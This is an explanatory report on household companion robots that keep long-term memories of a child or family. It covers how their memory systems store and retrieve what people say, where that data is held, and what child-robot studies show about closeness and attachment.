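# Companion robots that remember a child or family for decades: attachment, manipulation, consent and control of the memories

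## Household robots that remember a family, and how their memory works

A companion robot is a robot sold to keep people company, not only to do chores. Sony's robot dog Aibo is a well-known early example. Newer ones combine a large language model, software that produces text and can converse on almost any subject, with a database that lets the robot bring up next month what somebody told it today. Memory here means whatever the robot or its maker stores about past encounters and can use in later ones. A child who gets such a robot at four could in principle still be talking to it, or to a successor with the same database, at twenty-four. The question for this report is whether a robot that gathers such a history needs a different design from one that does not.

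Several things that families already own share some features of a household robot that remembers them. A smart speaker listens and answers, and its maker may keep the recordings, but it stays on a shelf, playing music and setting timers, and never approaches anyone. A chatbot app can remember as much as any robot, but it has no body and hears only the person who opens it, whereas a robot in the living room also hears visitors. A robotic toy without memory has a body but keeps no record of the child between uses. A dog remembers who feeds it and who shouts, but it cannot repeat a sentence it heard months ago, nobody can copy its memories, and no company receives them. A photo album may cover forty years of family life, but somebody chose every picture in it, and it cannot select a page to suit someone's mood.

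### What makers promised in 2026

The Familiar is a furry four-legged prototype from the start-up Familiar Machines & Magic. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, previously ran iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Angle showed the prototype in May 2026. Banino (2026) reports in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* that the company expects to put it on sale in 2027. The company intends it for adults. It says that, unlike older robot pets, the Familiar learns the routines, feelings and moods of the people it lives with and develops its personality alongside them. Co-founder Ira Renfrew told Banino that success would mean owners who end up "more connected to your life, not more attached to the machine".

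The Familiar avoids spoken conversation and responds to tone and body language with movement, according to Trend Hunter's *The Familiar Robot Pet Uses Ai-Driven Movement and Touch-Sensitive Fur*. Any memory it has would therefore show in what it does, such as coming over at the hour when somebody usually slumps. The Robot Report describes a behaviour engine that picks each response from the robot's personality, its memory and the situation, and Angle says that all of this runs on the device itself. The law scholar Ryan Calo describes the robot less warmly in *House Robots Are Coming*, writing that it goes from room to room "logging information about its owners". Both descriptions can be true, because running the software on the robot does not rule out the log leaving the house for a backup or a repair. The claims about how it works are founders' statements about a machine that no customer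 yet owns.

The U1, from the Chinese company UBTECH, is further along. UBTECH (2026) announced it as a range of humanoid robots with lifelike skin and faces, priced from 119,800 yuan (about $17,600), with a memory system called "Agent Memory OS". The company says vaguely that this will "establish a persistent digital life framework". According to Cheng, in *UBTech's UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home*, the robot is designed to continuously record, understand and respond to changes in the user's condition for as long as the product lasts. Of the promises makers made in 2026, this comes closest to a lifelong memory. The robot generally needs no wake word and decides for itself when to step in.

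In its launch announcement, UBTECH promises local-first processing, minimal dependence on the cloud and hardware safeguards that the user controls. Cheng reports that the company also says owners can view, export and delete their data at any time. UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists "edge-cloud collaborative intelligence" among the U1's technologies, meaning that the robot and remote servers share the work. This is compatible with minimal dependence on the cloud. But the U1's slower, deliberate mode of reasoning relies on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which normally need a data centre, so it is a fair guess that some of what a family says to a U1 is sent to remote servers.

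Sixth Tone reported during the presale that only adults can buy the robot. Children may well live with it anyway. UBTECH has announced plans to donate customised units every year to vulnerable groups, including children growing up apart from one or both parents.

Household robots that remember a family have hardly any track record. On 28 September 2026, UBTECH's online shop told a reporter for China's *National Business Daily* that the U1 was still on presale, but the company told the reporter the same morning that it had begun shipping in batches (杨, 2026, *独家|仿生机器人交付延期*). Cheng cites an estimate that under 0.8 percent of the roughly 18,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, or fewer than 150, went to private homes.

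### From a spoken sentence to a stored memory

Makers describe their memory systems mostly in slogans, but builders of research robots publish the details, so the mechanism is easier to see in their robots. The example used here and later is an invented child, Ana, who is four when the robot arrives in her home. One evening, she tells it that she is scared of the dark.

*Not Forgotten* (Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for Kim, a humanoid robot head. In this system, a microphone would pick up Ana's sentence and a speech-recognition program would turn it into a line of text. The tremble in her voice would be lost at this point unless another component noted it.

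Next the system must select what to keep. It may store the line word for word or have a language model reduce it to a fact ("Ana is afraid of the dark"). *Private Etymology* (Ueno, 2026) reports that current systems mainly store facts, summaries, preferences, persona information and the original turns of conversation. *M2HRI* (Hasan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-robot system that sorts memories by type. Working memory holds the last few exchanges and starts empty at each session. Semantic memory holds facts about people and things, such as Ana's name and her brother's. Episodic memory holds events with their time and setting, so the confession in pyjamas would go there. The system also feeds camera images to a model that describes the scene in words, so an entry can contain things nobody said aloud.

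Kim's system stores fragments of text from each turn of the conversation and adds an emotion label. A language model rates the speaker's valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to agitated), each on a scale from −1 to 1. The system then converts the text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. It saves the text, label and embedding together as one database entry.

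Three weeks later Ana asks for the light to stay on. The system converts the new sentence into numbers too, looks for stored entries with similar numbers, and copies the few best matches into the prompt, the text that the language model reads before it answers. The language model itself stores nothing about Ana and gets this information only through the prompt. Kim's prompt includes an instruction to use the memories naturally and not to force all of them into the reply. The search adds about 0.7 seconds.

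Aschenbrenner and colleagues tested Kim with adult viewers, who rated the version that remembered as more sociable. The researchers had filled the database by hand from a questionnaire on six preferences, so the study tested the search and the prompt, but not how well a machine picks out what matters from a four-year-old's talk.

A list of facts also misses part of the shared history, the past events that both child and robot can refer to, which includes private jokes and made-up words. Ueno argues that keeping data does not by itself create a developing relationship. If Ana starts to call her night lamp "the guard", a database can easily store the name, but it will usually not record who came up with it, whether Ana still likes it, or that it was funny only because of a particular evening.

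### How the robot picks one memory over another

The usual measure of "nearby" is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows. The calculation multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. With two numbers per list instead of 1,536, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, which means they point in almost the same direction. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0 because they are at right angles. Length doesn't affect the score, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point in the same direction, score exactly 1.

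Kim's system first fetches three times as many entries as it needs, by similarity alone. It then ranks these candidates by a score that adds a second ingredient, memory strength:

R = 50 × similarity + S

S = (age term + retrieval term + recency term) × emotion multiplier

The age term starts at 3 and falls to zero over ten days. The recency term starts at 1.5 and falls to zero twenty days after the system last used the entry. The retrieval term is 2 × ln(1 + N), where N is the number of past uses. The emotion multiplier is 1 plus half the remark's emotional intensity, which is √(valence² + arousal²), so a neutral remark has a multiplier of 1.

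Suppose Ana asks for the light and the system has to rank two memories. One, now thirty days old, is that she is afraid of the dark. The other is a remark from yesterday that her new lamp looks like a rabbit. The inputs below are invented, but the weights are those of Aschenbrenner and colleagues. Because the system has never used the lamp memory, its recency is measured from the day it was stored.

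| | "I'm scared of the dark" | "My lamp looks like a rabbit" |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to tonight's request | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Days since storage | 30 | 1 |
| Past uses | 3, the last 10 days ago | 0 |
| Valence and arousal | −0.6 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 |
| 50 × similarity | 31.00 | 31.50 |
| Age term | 0 | 2.70 |
| Retrieval term | 2.77 | 0 |
| Recency term | 0.75 | 1.43 |
| Emotion multiplier | 1.5 | 1 |
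| Strength S | 5.28 | 4.13 |
| Score R | 36.28 | 35.63 |

The lamp remark matches tonight's request more closely, but the fear ranks higher because the system has used that memory before and it carries strong emotion. The difference is small, and the lamp remark would have ranked higher if it had matched the request at 0.66. The designers intended relevance to be the main factor and strength to break ties.

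The effects of age and recency fade within three weeks, but the count of past uses never goes down, so over a longer period an entry's strength can become more than a tie-breaker. Suppose the robot brings up the fear at every bedtime for a year. With 365 uses, the last of them yesterday, the entry's strength is close to 20. A new neutral remark has a strength of 4.5, so to outrank the fear it would need to match the conversation better by about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. (The fear must still make the first cut, which is based on similarity alone.) Each use makes the next one likelier, though Ana may have stopped minding the dark months ago. Nobody has run Kim for a year, so this is only a calculation from the published weights, and a designer could fix the problem by capping the count. But a formula that works well over a few days can go wrong over a childhood. An entry whose strength has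 dropped to zero is harder to retrieve, but it has not been deleted from the database.

### Where the memory lies

By the time Ana is asleep, her sentence may have left traces in raw recordings, extracted facts and summaries, usage logs, and a model's weights. Some are stored on the robot and some on a company's servers, and the split varies by product.

Raw recordings are the sound or video itself. Amazon lets owners of its Astro home robot review and delete their voice recordings through their Alexa account, so the recordings are held by the company and not only on the robot. UBTECH also sells a small talking humanoid. Its *AI Wukong Robot Privacy Policy* (2026) states that voice data go to Alibaba's cloud for speech recognition and that the live video owners can watch in the app is not stored.

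The entries that the robot searches are extracted facts and summaries. Kim's database is local, but the text of every entry still leaves the house, because it goes to OpenAI for conversion into numbers. Hasan and colleagues' system does its processing on a workstation outside the robots. If a child asks the Wukong robot to remember her, her nickname and a numerical code of her face stay in the robot. But UBTECH sends records of her conversations to servers in mainland China and saves them as the robot's long-term or short-term memory "for a certain period of ...". The policy adds that the robot cannot keep different users' conversations apart, so what Ana says about the dark is stored with what her father says about his boss.

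UBTECH's servers record when the Wukong robot wakes up, when its camera switches on and how long people use it. These usage logs contain none of Ana's words, but if they show the robot waking at two in the morning, night after night, someone reading them could infer that a child isn't sleeping.

Model weights are the numbers inside a language model that training adjusts. If a maker trains its model on families' conversations, some information from those conversations enters the weights, but not as a single entry that anyone could look up or remove. Kim and the robots of Hasan and colleagues update only the database, not the model. UBTECH's policy for the Wukong robot permits using personal data to improve its services and develop new features, but does not mention training models on conversations. The weights are stored wherever the model runs. For the Familiar, that would be on the robot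 itself, while the Wukong robot uses Alibaba's Qwen model over the internet.

Where a robot's memory is stored determines who can read it and what can destroy it. If the memory is only in the robot, a fall down the stairs can destroy it. Memory kept on a server depends on the company staying in business, as owners of the children's robot Moxie learned when its maker ran out of money.

### A robot that forgets every night

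Many worries about companion robots would apply even if the robots had no memory. A robot can have big eyes, claim to be happy to see Ana and carry a camera into her bedroom without keeping anything from one day to the next. To identify which problems come from memory, we can compare Ana's robot with an identical one that loses everything it learned about the family each night. The second robot can comfort Ana when she says she is scared, but by the next evening it has forgotten, so she has to tell it again or go without comfort. If a problem occurs with both robots, memory is not the cause, but if it occurs only with the robot that remembers, or gets worse with that robot over the years, memory probably is.

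The comparison is fair only if the wipe covers the recordings, entries, logs and weights. If the robot greets Ana as a stranger but its maker keeps the transcripts, the information that matters for her privacy still exists, and the robot has only stopped using it in conversation. In the thought experiment, the maker could easily erase the recordings, entries and logs, and could reset the weights by restoring the same factory copy every night.

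No household robot has kept a family's conversations for decades. Language models good enough for open conversation have been in homes for only a few years. The longest known follow-up of families with a companion robot, a study of the reading robot Luka, covers four years, which would follow a child who got her robot at age four only until she was about eight.

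## What being remembered adds to a child's bond with a robot

*Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation* (van Straten, Kühne and colleagues, 2020) defines closeness as a feeling of connectedness or intimacy that could grow into a friendship. The researchers also wrote a questionnaire to measure a child's closeness to Nao, a small humanoid robot common in this research. The child rates five statements from 1 to 5, including "Nao is a friend" and "I feel comfortable around Nao". The researchers tested the questionnaire on 87 Dutch children aged 7 to 11, so nobody knows whether it would work for Ana at four.

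Shared history is harder to isolate, because researchers often treat it as one kind of personalisation. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of robots that use language models, does this. A child is remembered when the robot uses something from an earlier encounter with her. "You're back!" shows Ana that the robot has met her before, though it contains nothing about her tastes. But a robot can also personalise what it says without remembering anything. It can read Ana's name off a label, or mention rabbits because her father typed "likes rabbits" into an app. *Integrating emotional intelligence, memory architecture, and gestures* (2025) describes a robot tutor whose "past interaction record" is a profile that the researchers load in advance, so that the robot seems to know the student already.

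A robot whose memory is wiped every night could still greet Ana by name each morning if it had a label to read, but it could not continue a joke from the day before. Several experiments on memory tested things that this robot could do just as well.

In *Young Users' Perception of a Social Robot Displaying Familiarity and Eliciting Disclosure* (2015), Kruijff-Korbayová, Oleari and colleagues had 19 Italian children aged 5 to 12 play quizzes and movement games with a Nao robot. With nine of the children, the robot used their names and referred to earlier play. With the other ten, it used neutral phrases. After the first session, all nine children in the first group called the robot a friend, compared with four of the ten in the second. That is a large gap, but the children had known the robot for less than an hour, and it could use a name and mention a game they had just finished without a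 memory that lasts overnight. On another questionnaire, which asked the children to choose between "stranger", "friend", "parent" and several other options, the two groups did not differ significantly in any session.

The same researchers also ran an experiment at a summer camp for children with diabetes. The robot chatted with some of the children about their hobbies and daily lives during the games. Nine of the ten children it chatted with booked another session, compared with two of the ten who played without the chat. The robot only had to ask the children about themselves and didn't need to remember earlier meetings.

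### An hour with PIPER

*Persistent Memory in Repeated Child-Robot Conversations* (Leite, Pereira and Lehman, 2017) analyses experimental data from 67 children aged 4 to 10. Each child had four short conversations with PIPER, a robot torso standing in a corridor, on the way to and from games in other rooms. A hidden operator moved PIPER's arms and head and chose the menu option closest to the child's answer, and software then produced the reply. Every child wore a tag with a cartoon character's name, and PIPER used that name with all of them, so the use of names was not part of the comparison.

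The control version of PIPER kept nothing between conversations, so it had to ask each child which game they had just played. A second version remembered, so it said "you're back!" and went straight to asking whether the storytelling had been fun. A third version remembered and also volunteered opinions that matched the child's, for example by saying it hoped the child's favourite superhero had been in the story. It got this information from choices and rating forms that the children completed in the other rooms. The third version therefore combined shared history with information the children had never told it, as in the example of the father with the app.

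The children rated how much they liked talking to PIPER after the first and the last conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version of PIPER | Ages 4–6, first → last | Ages 7–10, first → last |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 4.14 → 4.64 | 4.54 → 4.62 |
| Memory | 4.39 → 4.31 | 4.25 → 4.58 |
| Memory and matching opinions | 4.82 → 4.64 | 3.91 → 4.46 |

Averaged over all ages, the robot's memory made no significant difference to how children's liking for it changed. But younger children's liking rose only when the robot had no memory, while older children's rose mainly when it did. This difference by age was statistically significant, and it is the result later papers cite.

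It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because of where the groups started.

The first conversation was the same for everybody apart from the goodbye, so the differences in the first ratings are mostly chance. The older children with the third version gave the lowest first ratings and had the most room to rise, but their final ratings were still slightly below those of the older children whose robot had no memory. Among the younger children, the final ratings for those two versions were both 4.64. Part of the age pattern may therefore be scores drifting back towards the average.

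The children's facial expressions are further evidence. In the last conversation, the third version guessed which game had been the child's favourite ("I bet it was storytelling!"). Children showed positive emotion in 36 percent of the coded moments, against 16 percent with the second version and 21 percent with no memory. Only the difference between the third and second versions was significant. The second version had also collected enough information to guess, but the experiment was designed so that it could not. Leite and colleagues conclude that small signs of recognition mattered only to the older children, while a remark that drew on all the information collected about the child worked at all ages. They suggest that the younger children may have missed the small signs, or may enjoy plain questions and answers.

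They also asked the children which of the robots they had met that day was the smartest. PIPER got 9 of 22 votes without memory, 13 of 22 with it and 16 of 22 with matching opinions. The paper reports the difference as significant, but its test statistic (χ² = 5.24 with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

All four conversations took place within about an hour, so a robot whose memory was wiped every night would have behaved the same as the versions with memory. The experiment tested whether children like a robot to refer back to things, but it did not measure how a record kept for months affects the bond.

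### Five conversations in two months

The best evidence on what being remembered adds to a child's bond with a robot comes from *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship* (Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks, 2022). At a Dutch school, 46 children, nearly all aged 8 to 10, had five conversations of about fifteen minutes each over two months with Hero, a Nao robot that ran without an operator. The children were in two groups, and both followed the same story, in which Hero trains for the Robot Olympics and eventually wins a silver medal.

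With 24 of the children, the robot used what they had told it. A child who liked sheep later heard about sheep, and a child who had agreed to coach Hero stayed its coach. With the other 22, the robot said generic lines of equal length at the same points. From the second session on, the two versions differed about once a minute. Two children in the group without memory dropped out after three sessions, leaving 44 for the analysis.

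| Measure after the fifth session (scale 1–5) | With memory | Without memory | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness (mean) | 3.95 | 3.41 | Yes, partial η² = 0.40 |
| Willingness to continue (median) | 4.8 | 4.3 | Yes, d = 0.85 |
| Continuity between conversations (median) | 4.75 | 3.50 | Yes, d = 2.57 |
| Familiarity of the conversation (median) | 4.67 | 4.33 | No |
| Similarity to the robot (median) | 3.75 | 3.38 | No |

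Partial η² is the share of the variation in scores that the difference between the groups accounts for, once other measured factors are set aside. Cohen's d is a difference measured in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effects on closeness and willingness are therefore large. The even larger effect on continuity mostly confirms that the children noticed the experimental manipulation, since the questions covered things like whether each conversation seemed to start from scratch.

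Children's closeness to the robot was about the same with and without memory after the first and third sessions. It then fell by more than half a point in both groups, but less in the group with memory. Ligthart and colleagues offer a harmless explanation for the fall: children may at first rate the friendship they imagine and later the one they have. Still, memory only slowed a decline in this study, a more modest result than the deepening bond that makers advertise.

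The result on willingness to continue is also less solid than its effect size suggests. Across all five sessions, neither the difference between the groups (p = 0.17) nor the difference in their trends (p = 0.07) was significant. A follow-up test found the gap in the last session.

The children also did not disclose more about themselves to the robot with memory. The researchers measured disclosure by counting the words in answers to questions such as why chili pepper was the child's favourite pizza topping. *Getting acquainted* (2022) found that the intimacy of children's disclosures is an important predictor of how well a relationship with a robot forms, and questions about pizza give children little chance to say anything intimate. The null result may therefore be due more to the questions than to the robot's memory.

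A bigger problem is that the version with memory differed in other ways too. Only that version used the children's names and greeted them with a "secret handshake", a dance move that each child had helped to invent. On average, 44 percent of the children smiled at the handshake, while 14 percent of the other group smiled at an ordinary wave. The children may have enjoyed being remembered, or just found a dance more fun than a wave. Remarks that recalled something personal also did better than generic ones (36 percent against 6). This is stronger evidence that memory itself had an effect, although a single person coded all the expressions.

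It is also unclear whether being remembered made children like one robot more or being forgotten made them like the other less. The robot without memory asked children about themselves but never used their answers, which may have put some of them off. This makes little difference to a family choosing between Ana's robot and the one wiped nightly, but it matters to a designer, because a robot that openly tells children it starts afresh each day might disappoint them less than one that seems not to have listened.

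Each child spent about 75 minutes with Hero in total. If Ana talks to her robot for half an hour a day, she will pass that mark on the third day. The difference in closeness appeared only between the third and fifth sessions, and nobody knows whether it would have grown, stayed the same or disappeared by the fiftieth. For children of about eight to ten, there is reasonable evidence that references to their past help keep a robot likeable over some weeks. For four-year-olds, the only evidence comes from an hour with PIPER, and it weakly suggests the opposite. Neither experiment measured attachment, the lasting kind of bond in which a child seeks comfort from someone and is distressed by separation.

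### Robots with language models

Hero and PIPER followed scripts with gaps for the child's answers. A language model can include a memory in almost any sentence, which might make being remembered more pleasant or more unsettling. Researchers are already preparing language-model robots for children. *Towards a Child-Appropriate LLM for Child–Robot Conversation* (Rudenko, Norman and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to judge whether a language model is fit to talk with preschoolers, and *Facilitating Co-regulation* (Li, Schijve and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot for parents and children to use together. But no child study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared a language-model robot with memory to the same robot without memory.

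In the most direct recent comparison, Aschenbrenner and colleagues showed each of 43 people, mostly students, recruited through a university's mailing lists, two videos of the robot head Kim answering the same six prompts. In one video Kim suggested ordering pizza. In the other it suggested a dish such as ramen and added that the viewer had mentioned it as a favourite comfort meal. On scales from 1 to 7, viewers rated Kim higher with memory than without it for sociability (4.40 against 3.77, d = 0.60), trustworthiness (4.09 against 3.21, d = 0.62) and warmth (3.91 against 3.07, d = 0.56). Ratings of how alive or how intelligent and purposeful Kim seemed did not change significantly. Asked which version they preferred, 27 viewers chose the one with memory and 16 the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

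The viewers had entered ramen in an online form a week earlier and had never told Kim about it, so by the distinction above this was personalisation, not shared history. Repeating an answer from the form still made the robot seem more trustworthy.

Kim did not seem creepier with memory, either. The average disturbance rating was 4.22 without memory and 4.23 with it. Both are slightly above the middle of the scale, so viewers found the head somewhat disturbing in either case. The memories concerned morning drinks and travel plans, and Aschenbrenner and colleagues acknowledge that people might react differently if a robot unexpectedly recalled something sensitive in a live conversation.

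In Hasan and colleagues' two-robot system, long-term memory clearly improved users' sense that the robots knew their preferences, but improved the naturalness of the conversation less. Without it, the robots still kept track of the current session and seemed impersonal rather than broken. A robot whose memory was wiped every night could therefore converse quite well within a single day.

### When a reminder is unwelcome

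Children can also like a robot less when it remembers them. In *I Remember You! Interaction with Memory for an Empathic Virtual Robotic Tutor* (Hastie, Lim and colleagues, 2016), 36 pupils aged 11 and 12 practised map reading with a robot called Susie for five minutes, then went on an outdoor treasure hunt with Susie's face on a tablet. For half of them, Susie kept referring to the practice session, for instance by reminding them that they had used the compass before. These pupils strayed from the route less often, scoring 9.89 out of 11 against 9.22 for the others. But they liked Susie less (3.83 against 4.33 on a five-point scale) and found the instructions harder to follow.

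The researchers measured performance on the hunt and gave no test afterwards, so the result doesn't show a gain in learning, though people sometimes cite it as one. The pupils also worked in pairs that shared one score, but the analysis counted every pupil separately. Counting each pair once would leave 18 scores, too few for a difference of this size to reach significance. The group with memory had already rated Susie a little lower before the hunt (4.11 against 4.33), so the reminders explain at most part of the gap in liking. The researchers guess that Susie came across as a hard taskmaster, which sounds plausible, since pupils on a day out may not want to be reminded of their lessons.

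The content and timing of a reminder probably matter as much as the memory behind it. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, asked eight users of companion apps about times when an app had remembered something well or badly. One praised a companion that asked whether the latest batch of jasmine had dried yet. But the same person was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" because they had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another user wanted an iced drink and got a reminder to avoid cold ones.

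Guo and colleagues used these interviews to write instructions for a language model to check five things before it uses a memory. With Ana's fear of the dark, the model would first check that the fear is Ana's and not her brother's, and that she still has it. It would then check whether she has asked it not to bring the subject up, whether the memory improves the answer, and whether there is a reason to use it now. Finally, it would avoid reading too much into the memory, since a child who dislikes the dark is not necessarily an anxious child. The model can then ignore the memory, act on it silently by leaving a light on, mention it, or ask permission without revealing what it is about.

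The evidence that this works is thin. Guo and colleagues generated 400 pairs of replies, one in each pair with the instructions and one without, and had two other language models choose the better reply. Replies with the instructions won more often than they lost, by 15 percentage points with one judge and 23 with the other. In a smaller comparison, against a prompt with the same general advice but no rules about memory, the margins fell to about 6 and 8 points. No human rated the replies. In one case the instructions made the model so cautious that it asked what "that thing" was instead of suggesting the two worries the user had already described.

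Findings also differ on how openly a robot should refer to the past. Campos, Kennedy and Lehman (2018), in *Challenges in Exploiting Conversational Memory in Human-Agent Interaction*, put a chatting robot in an office for 14 days. Even after 474 conversations with 28 people, it had trouble using its history with each of them, and the researchers stress that a robot should signal explicitly when it recalls an earlier episode. The app users, by contrast, liked a companion to carry on from last time without announcing that it remembered. The best approach may depend partly on the child's age. If four-year-olds miss subtle hints, as they may have done with PIPER, Ana at four will need to hear plainly that the robot is talking about last week, but at ten she may find the same announcement tiresome.

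Over the years, checking whether a memory still holds becomes the hardest of the five checks. One app user complained that the companion still treated them as guarded long after they had opened up, and another thought it should remember a passing mood for a week at most. Children change faster than adults do. Leite and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a robot meant for long-term use with children would need a theory of how long to keep treating what a child has said as true, and they kept their own experiment short partly because they had no such theory. When Ana is eight and has a friend staying the night, she may not want the robot to mention that she used to be scared of the dark, even if the memory is accurate.

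## Attachment, and whether it lasts

The questionnaires about Nao and Hero measured closeness, which a child can feel toward a classmate she will have forgotten in two years. Attachment is narrower. John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist, developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s to explain why small children protest and then despair when they are separated from their mothers, even if somebody else feeds them and keeps them warm. He concluded that a child forms a lasting bond with one or a few particular people she relies on for protection, and that a kind stranger cannot simply replace them.

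Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who had worked with Bowlby, found a way to observe the bond. In her Strange Situation procedure, a one-year-old plays in an unfamiliar room while the mother twice leaves and comes back, and researchers watch what the child does, above all at the reunions. Psychologists in this tradition look for four signs of attachment:

- The child tries to stay near the person.
- She turns to the person when something upsets her.
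- She uses the person as a base, exploring a strange place more boldly when the person is there.
- She is distressed when the person goes away.

Any one of these can occur without attachment. Ana may like her robot and run to greet it after preschool, but not want it when she has fallen off a swing. Or she may just be used to it. If the robot tells her a story every evening, she will complain on the evening it doesn't. But if she settles when her father reads to her instead, she missed the story rather than the robot.

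A blanket is harder to tell apart from an attachment figure. In 1951 Donald Winnicott, an English paediatrician and psychoanalyst, introduced the term "transitional object" for the blanket or soft toy that a small child clings to at bedtime or when her mother is away. It comforts her, and losing it can distress her. But the blanket does nothing, so the child supplies the comfort herself. Winnicott noted that the object must never change unless the child changes it, which is why many parents learn not to wash it, whereas a robot that remembers changes with every conversation. He also wrote that the object gradually loses its importance over the years, and that the child neither forgets it nor mourns it.

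People also confuse attachment with caregiving. Bowlby treated attachment, in which a child seeks care, as separate from giving care. Cagiltay, Michaelis and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Children's Preferences for Taking Care of a Social Robot*, describe an earlier study in which toddlers at a childcare centre put a blanket on a robot and said "night-night". The toddlers were affectionate, but they were playing the parent. Much of the behaviour that people describe as attachment to robots is caregiving like this.

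### How soon children stop seeking a robot out

Children attached to a robot would keep going back to it. The best evidence on whether children do comes from a Dutch project with Cozmo, a small bulldozer-like robot that shows facial expressions on a display and makes speech-like sounds. In 2019 the researchers gave a Cozmo to each of several hundred families with a child aged eight or nine. They questioned the children once beforehand and five times afterwards, about two weeks apart.

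According to *Children's intention to adopt social robots*, 82 percent of 570 children were willing, beforehand, to have the robot Cozmo at home. *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024) followed 321 children who got one, and their use of it dropped most sharply after two to four weeks. Chiara de Jong's thesis, *Children and social robots* (2022), reports that slightly under 30 percent used it consistently for all eight weeks. Most of the others stopped using it or used it only occasionally, mainly because of competition from other toys and a lack of motivation to play with it. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Social robots and children* (2022), de Jong did not think the novelty had simply worn off, though that seems hard to distinguish from a lack of motivation.

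Children's belief that Cozmo could think and feel faded less than their interest in playing with it. Kühne, Peter and colleagues (2024) asked 342 of the children how far they agreed with statements such as "Cozmo can be happy and angry" and "Cozmo can think for itself". On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.88 before they met the robot, 3.42 after half an hour of play, 3.43 two weeks later and 3.22 at the end. A statistical model divided the children into a group of 266, whose scores stayed well above their starting point, and a group of 76, whose scores fell back to about where they had begun. Parents' reports of trouble with other children did not predict which group a child belonged to, so there was no sign that lonely children were more likely to believe the robot had a mind.

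So a child can keep believing that a robot has feelings and still stop playing with it. Sharan, Peter and colleagues (2025) tested whether children who came to see Cozmo more as a companion later felt more strongly that they were dealing with a social being, in a later analysis of the same project titled *Robots as Social Companions?*. Once they separated changes within each child from lasting differences between children, they found no consistent link in either direction.

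Cozmo couldn't hold a conversation, and a robot that talks and remembers might keep children's interest for longer. Cagiltay, White and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factors that Shape Children's Long Term Engagement*, put such a robot in 14 homes for four weeks. Children aged 10 to 12 read science books to it, and it greeted them by name and referred to books they had already read together. How long the children kept reading with it depended heavily on holidays, visitors, after-school activities, their parents' involvement and their own interests. Every family's robot had memory, so we can't tell whether the children would have stopped sooner without it.

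### Robovie and the closet

The other signs concern what a child does when she is upset or when the robot goes away. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports a study in which 90 children aged 9, 12 or 15 each spent fifteen minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Robovie showed the child an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, and 94 percent of the children gave it one. Then a second experimenter interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair and, at the closet door, said it was scared because the closet was dark. The experimenter put it in anyway, and an interviewer then questioned the child for 50 minutes.

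| Percentage of children who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| they might like Robovie's company if lonely | 80 | 97 | 77 |
| they might go to Robovie for comfort if sad | 53 | 60 | 52 |
| they could trust Robovie with a secret | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Robovie could be their friend | 83 | 87 | 60 |
| it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 |

Overall, 54 percent objected to putting Robovie in the closet. 98 percent said it would be wrong to do the same to a person, and everyone said a broom could go in. Only 14 percent thought that nobody could own Robovie, and 11 percent thought that nobody could sell it. When asked whether Robovie was alive, 38 percent would not say yes or no.

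The children may only have been playing along, since the psychologist Herbert Clark had argued that people treat robots as they treat characters in a play, getting involved without mistaking the actor for King Lear. Kahn and colleagues reply that the children kept to their views through a long interview with challenging questions, and had behaved towards Robovie accordingly. They also cite a dissertation by Rachel Severson, who asked children directly whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. Children who said a stuffed dog had feelings turned out to be pretending, but those who said the dinosaur had feelings were not.

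The reply is fairly convincing about what the children believed, but it doesn't show that they were attached to Robovie. They had known it for fifteen minutes and were guessing what they might do if they were sad. Objecting to the closet is a judgement about fairness, which a child could also make on behalf of a stranger. Few children spoke up at the time, and the researchers coded spoken responses to the scene in at most 4 percent of them. The robot had also objected to being put away, and there was no comparison group of children who saw it go without protest. The experiment does show that children will consider confiding in a robot after very little time with it. Robovie had not met any of them before, so a robot whose memory was wiped every night could have produced the same answers.

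None of these researchers tested whether a child explores more boldly with a robot beside her. They could have adapted Ainsworth's procedure by bringing a four-year-old into an unfamiliar room on three separate days, once with her robot, once with a favourite soft toy and once with neither.

### Luka after four years

Eight weeks with Cozmo is too short to show whether a bond lasts. For *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) returned to Toronto-area families who had taken part in a 2021 study, when their children were three to six. Each family had a Luka, an owl-shaped robot about 24 centimetres tall that recognises the pages of picture books and reads them aloud. The researchers reached 19 of the 20 families in spring 2025. The children were now seven to ten and had outgrown the books, but 18 families still had the robot.

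The families estimated that their use of Luka fell a great deal after the first year and then stayed low. About half still occasionally had Luka tell a story or entertain someone, often a younger sibling. Others used it to play music or remind a child of chores, or kept it on display. Many kept charging it, which one parent compared to watering a plant.

Twelve of the 19 families spoke of the robot with affection or as if it were a person. Lucas, who was nine, said Luka was "kind of like my little brother" and that he would be sad if it were gone. Ten children, usually with an embarrassed laugh, suggested that it had feelings or got lonely when it was off for too long. For many parents it was a keepsake, like a baby book. One parent said the family did not think it was alive, but throwing it out would feel wrong, "like throwing away a gift".

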